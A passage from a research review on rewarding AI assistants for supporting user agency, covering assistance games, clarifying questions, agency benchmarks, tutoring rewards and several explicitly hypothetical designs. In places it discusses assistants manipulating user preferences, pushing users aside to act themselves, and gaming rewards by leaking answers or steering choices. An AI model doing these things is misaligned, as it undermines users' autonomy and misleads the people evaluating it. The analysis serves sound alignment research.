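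*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for changing them. It compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences and finds that each either tends towards undesirable influence or is too cautious. Empowerment doesn't solve this problem by itself. In the example with two job offers, none of the scores changed when the assistant talked the person into wanting something else.

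### Training towards a goal the assistant can't see

Laidlaw and colleagues show that an assistant can help without a stated goal or an empowerment term. In their Minecraft game, the person sees a plan of a house and the assistant doesn't. Both receive +1 for each correct block that either of them places or removes, and −1 for each incorrect one. A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because the assistant's early guesses were usually wrong and lowered its reward. The successful method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block the person wants in each location and what they will do next, and a search through possible futures uses those predictions to choose the assistant's move.

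With a simulated person, this assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the others.

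Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct actions. They warn that such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself. An empowerment term would discourage this, but so would going back to the shared reward.

A proposed but untested version for language models would treat messages as the actions and written task descriptions as the hidden goals. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task.

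Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model in much this way. They score a reply m by how well the whole conversation is likely to turn out:

$$\text{MR}(m \mid t, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(t, m, f \mid g)\big].$$

Here, t is the conversation so far, f is a simulated continuation and g is the user's hidden goal. The score R* rewards a final result that matches a reference answer, adds a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the user. Training raised a small Llama model's pass rate on coding problems from 9.3% to 13%, and its accuracy on hard maths problems from 11% to 16.5%.

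The model also asked for clarification on 53% of a separate set of ambiguous questions, up from 16%. But it answered only 72% of unambiguous questions directly, down from 90%. In a writing study with 201 people, the model raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

Training a model to ask good questions can also make it better at completing tasks. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for asking relevant, specific questions in a set format, with no reward for finishing the task. The model's success rate on tasks such as booking restaurants still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%.

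Kim and colleagues study users who couldn't answer such questions. Their simulated user has a tree of wishes that go from general to specific, such as from "includes an animal" to "includes a tabby cat", and can express a wish only after the assistant's replies have revealed it. The assistant earns a point for each wish it uncovers and loses up to a point for a long reply. In creative writing, the best version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 45.2% on a measure of wishes uncovered, while the same model scored 39% when it was only instructed to help users discover what they want.

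The evidence from people is weaker. There were 75 participants, and 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the instructed one. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between the trained and original models is one person.

This reward comes closest to option value because it gives credit for making possibilities visible. However, the tree exists before the conversation starts, so the simulated user can discover only wishes they already have. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may form goals out of whatever the assistant shows them. For example, a student who sees three good arguments for a phone ban and none against it may form a belief in banning phones that only appears to be a discovery.

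### Rewarding respect for the user's agency

Instead of estimating influence or goals, a judge can score whether a reply supports the user's agency. *HumanAgencyBench* has 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours, and a language model grades every reply by deducting points for listed faults. These are the averages for 25 models:

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
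| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Respecting an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Correcting a mistake the user hasn't asked about | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Returning a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage Learning | Guiding the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
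| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declining to act as, say, a romantic partner | 33.0% |

A model can score high on one of these behaviours and low on another. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest of any developer's on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% and the later Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7%. GPT-5 and other models that were new at the time scored 62% to 81% on clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored below 10%. All of these models have since been replaced, so the averages describe assistants of 2024 and 2025.

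The benchmark's creators advise developers not to train on the scores, and the rubric for learning shows why. It deducts seven of ten points if a reply gives the final answer and four if it asks no guiding questions. In the tests, the user has asked for guidance without the answer, but a model trained on the rubric might also withhold answers from people who need them.

Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, did turn judgements of this kind into an objective. Their setting is emotional support, where an assistant may encourage dependence or apply pressure in the name of care. Four small models rate each reply from 1 to 5, and the ratings combine into

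$$U = \text{autonomy} - \text{dependency} - 1.25\,\text{coercion} + 0.35\,\text{support}.$$

Manir and Oates chose the weights by hand. Under these weights, a reply can lose almost three points of support for every point of autonomy it gains without lowering U. For example, if "It's entirely up to you" rates 5 for autonomy and 1 each for dependency, coercion and support, its U is 3.1. A warm, practical reply that rates 4 for autonomy, 2 for dependency, 1 for coercion and 5 for support has a U of 2.5.

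The experiment used a small Qwen model and 2,000 synthetic dialogues. For each message, the system wrote five candidate replies, one of them with less random wording when the user seemed vulnerable, and kept the one with the highest U. Another version of the model was trained on pairs of replies ranked by U. On 200 test dialogues, the average U was 0.16 for the ordinary fine-tuned model, 0.34 for the version trained on pairs and 0.41 for the system that chose among candidates.

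About four-fifths of the gain from choosing among candidates came from lower coercion ratings. Autonomy ratings rose only from 3.79 to 3.81, and support ratings didn't change. The same models both chose and graded the replies, which may have inflated the gain. Without the candidate adjusted for vulnerability, choosing the highest-scoring reply gave an average of 0.025, worse than the ordinary model, which is hard to explain. In the only human check, one annotator preferred the system's reply in 14 of 24 cases. If the annotator had no real preference, a result at least this good would occur about 27% of the time.

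### What the person can do afterwards

Research on tutoring measures what students can do once the assistant is gone, which is closer to empowerment. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) cites a randomised study in which students with an unrestricted chatbot did better during practice but worse on a later test without it. A version that withheld answers kept the gain during practice and removed the loss on the test.

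Rewarding later performance works only if the test is hard to cheat. According to *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), an earlier method tested a simulated student on the same problem with the tutor's words still visible, so the easiest way for the tutor to earn reward was to tell the student the answer. The paper proposes testing on a different problem, letting the student consult only their own notes, and penalizing the tutor for giving answers.

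The quality of the tutor also depends on the simulated student. *StudentSim* (2026) reports that a simulator trained to behave like real chess students produced a better tutor than GPT-5.4 did in the student role. *PEARL* (2026) instead has a judge rate the tutoring conversation on qualities such as not leaking the answer. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), frequent rewards are easy to learn from but also easy to game, while delayed outcomes are closer to real learning but noisy and dependent on the simulator.

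A test of unaided performance estimates how likely someone is to reach one particular goal, so it provides one term in Heitzig and Potham's attainable-goals score. The designer still has to decide that the tested skill matters. The table shows what each signal would need and what it would probably favour when the student asks for help with the phone essay.

| Training signal | What it needs | What it would favour |
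|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | Hidden tasks, a model of the user and a judge | The essay the student has in mind, with questions where that is unclear |
| Simulated future turns | The same, plus reference essays | Early questions that bring the final essay closer to the reference |
| Wishes uncovered | A tree of wishes and a simulated user | Contrasting arguments until the student recognises one they like |
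| Quality of questions | A judge | A precise question about the assignment |
| Autonomy-weighted utility | Rated examples and four weights | Gentle encouragement with little direction |
| Later unaided performance | A test and a simulated student | Practice that carries over to the next essay |
| Effective empowerment | Records of choices and outcomes | Leaving the student with undecided choices that change the outcome |
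| Attainable goals | A list of goals and a model of the student | Help that widens what the student could go on to do |

The following three combinations are designs, not findings, and their numbers are invented.

### Design: a goal reward with an empowerment term

An assistant's reward could be R_goal for the essay plus λ times an attainable-goals score for what the student can do afterwards without help. Suppose the score covers two goals, defending the essay in class and writing the next one alone, with ζ = 2.

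| What the assistant does | Chance of a good essay | Chance of defending it | Chance of writing the next one | Attainable goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the essay | 95% | 40% | 30% | −2.00 bits |
| Coaches the student through a draft | 85% | 80% | 50% | −0.17 bits |
| Teaches and writes nothing | 40% | 85% | 55% | 0.04 bits |

If R_goal is the chance of a good essay, the assistant learns to coach when λ is between about 0.05 and 2.2. With a smaller λ it writes the essay itself, and with a larger λ it gives the student a lesson, even the night before the deadline. We can't choose λ by goal reward alone, because the goal reward is always highest when λ is zero.

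The assistant's incentives also depend on the measure. Effective empowerment would reward it for making a student who had already picked a side less certain. Channel capacity would reward it for offering choices of font and title, the kind of irrelevant influence Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn about.

If the score is based on attainable goals, the assistant could game it by drilling the student on expected test questions or by exploiting a simulated student who learns too easily. Using new topics and the student's own notes would make drilling less effective. An experiment could randomly assign real students to an assistant with the empowerment term, one without it, or one that follows a fixed rule like Pisan's, which caps how much help each reply may give. Researchers would grade the essay each student wrote with the assistant and another the student wrote alone a week later. If students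 using the fixed-rule assistant did as well on both essays as those whose assistant had the empowerment term, the term would be unnecessary.

### Design: a limit on lost options

Here the assistant would maximise R_goal while keeping

$$C_{\text{after}}(g) \ge C_{0}(g) - \delta \quad\text{for every goal } g \text{ on a list}.$$

C₀ is the student's chance of reaching goal g without the assistant, C_after is their chance after its help, and δ is the largest loss allowed. The list of goals might include arguing either side, recovering an earlier draft and finishing alone. Under this limit, a gain on one goal couldn't make up for a loss on another, as it could under Heitzig and Potham's limit on the combined total.

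The assistant would learn to save the student's draft before rewriting it, and to leave the student enough time to change their mind. The limit would seldom matter in an ordinary chat, because the student can ignore a reply. It would matter more for an assistant that edits files or submits work.

A limit that compares each reply only with the situation just before it would let small losses add up. If every reply may lower a chance by 1% of its current value, thirty replies can reduce a 90% chance to 67%. Measuring from the start of the conversation would prevent this, but it would also count the student's own decision to argue for a ban as a loss, since switching sides gets harder as the deadline approaches. The designer could exempt losses the student chooses, but the assistant would then have a reason to talk the student into choosing them. The assistant could also meet the limit by doing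 very little.

To test the limit, researchers could have students write essays with an editing assistant that either has the limit or doesn't, and after an hour tell half of each group to argue the opposite side. Comparing how long those students take to recover would show whether the limit makes it easier to change course. Comparing the other students' essays would show how much the limit lowers quality when the goal stays the same.

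### Design: empowerment only for handing back a choice

Developers could train the assistant on R_goal alone and give it a separate rule for when to stop and let the student decide. An assistance game already contains such a rule. The assistant should ask when the expected gain from knowing the student's preference before it acts, calculated as for plans A and B, exceeds the penalty for asking, c.

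Suppose an essay on the student's preferred side is worth 1 and an essay on the other side is worth 0.2. If the assistant thinks both preferences are equally likely, asking raises the expected value by 0.4. If it is 95% sure the student favours a ban, asking raises it by only 0.04, which is less than c = 0.05, so the assistant writes the essay without asking.

Empowerment makes a difference only in the second situation. The student could still pick either side, so the channel capacity of the choice is 1 bit, and under a rule based on capacity the assistant would let the student choose. Effective empowerment is only 0.29 bits, and under the stopping rule used by Ellis and colleagues the assistant would write the side it expects. By the assistant's own estimate, the burden of asking slightly outweighs the benefit, so asking is justified only if that estimate is wrong or if the assistant has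 shaped the preference it now predicts, as in the sessions Bhat and colleagues studied. The designer would also have to group outcomes so that a choice of font doesn't count as much as a choice of side.

The assistant could game this rule by steering the student before it asks. It might offer an outline with four reasons for a ban and then ask which side the student prefers, or offer two drafts that both support a ban. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that keeping the final say over whether to use an AI's work doesn't by itself give a person control over what the work does.

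In an experiment, students would write down their own view in a note that the assistant can't see. Three assistants would then each ask the same number of questions. One would ask its questions at points where the expected gain is largest, another where the choice changes the essay most, and the third at random points. Researchers would compare each essay with the student's note and count later revisions. Some students will change their minds for good reasons, so the researchers should also ask students a week later whether they still agree with what they submitted.
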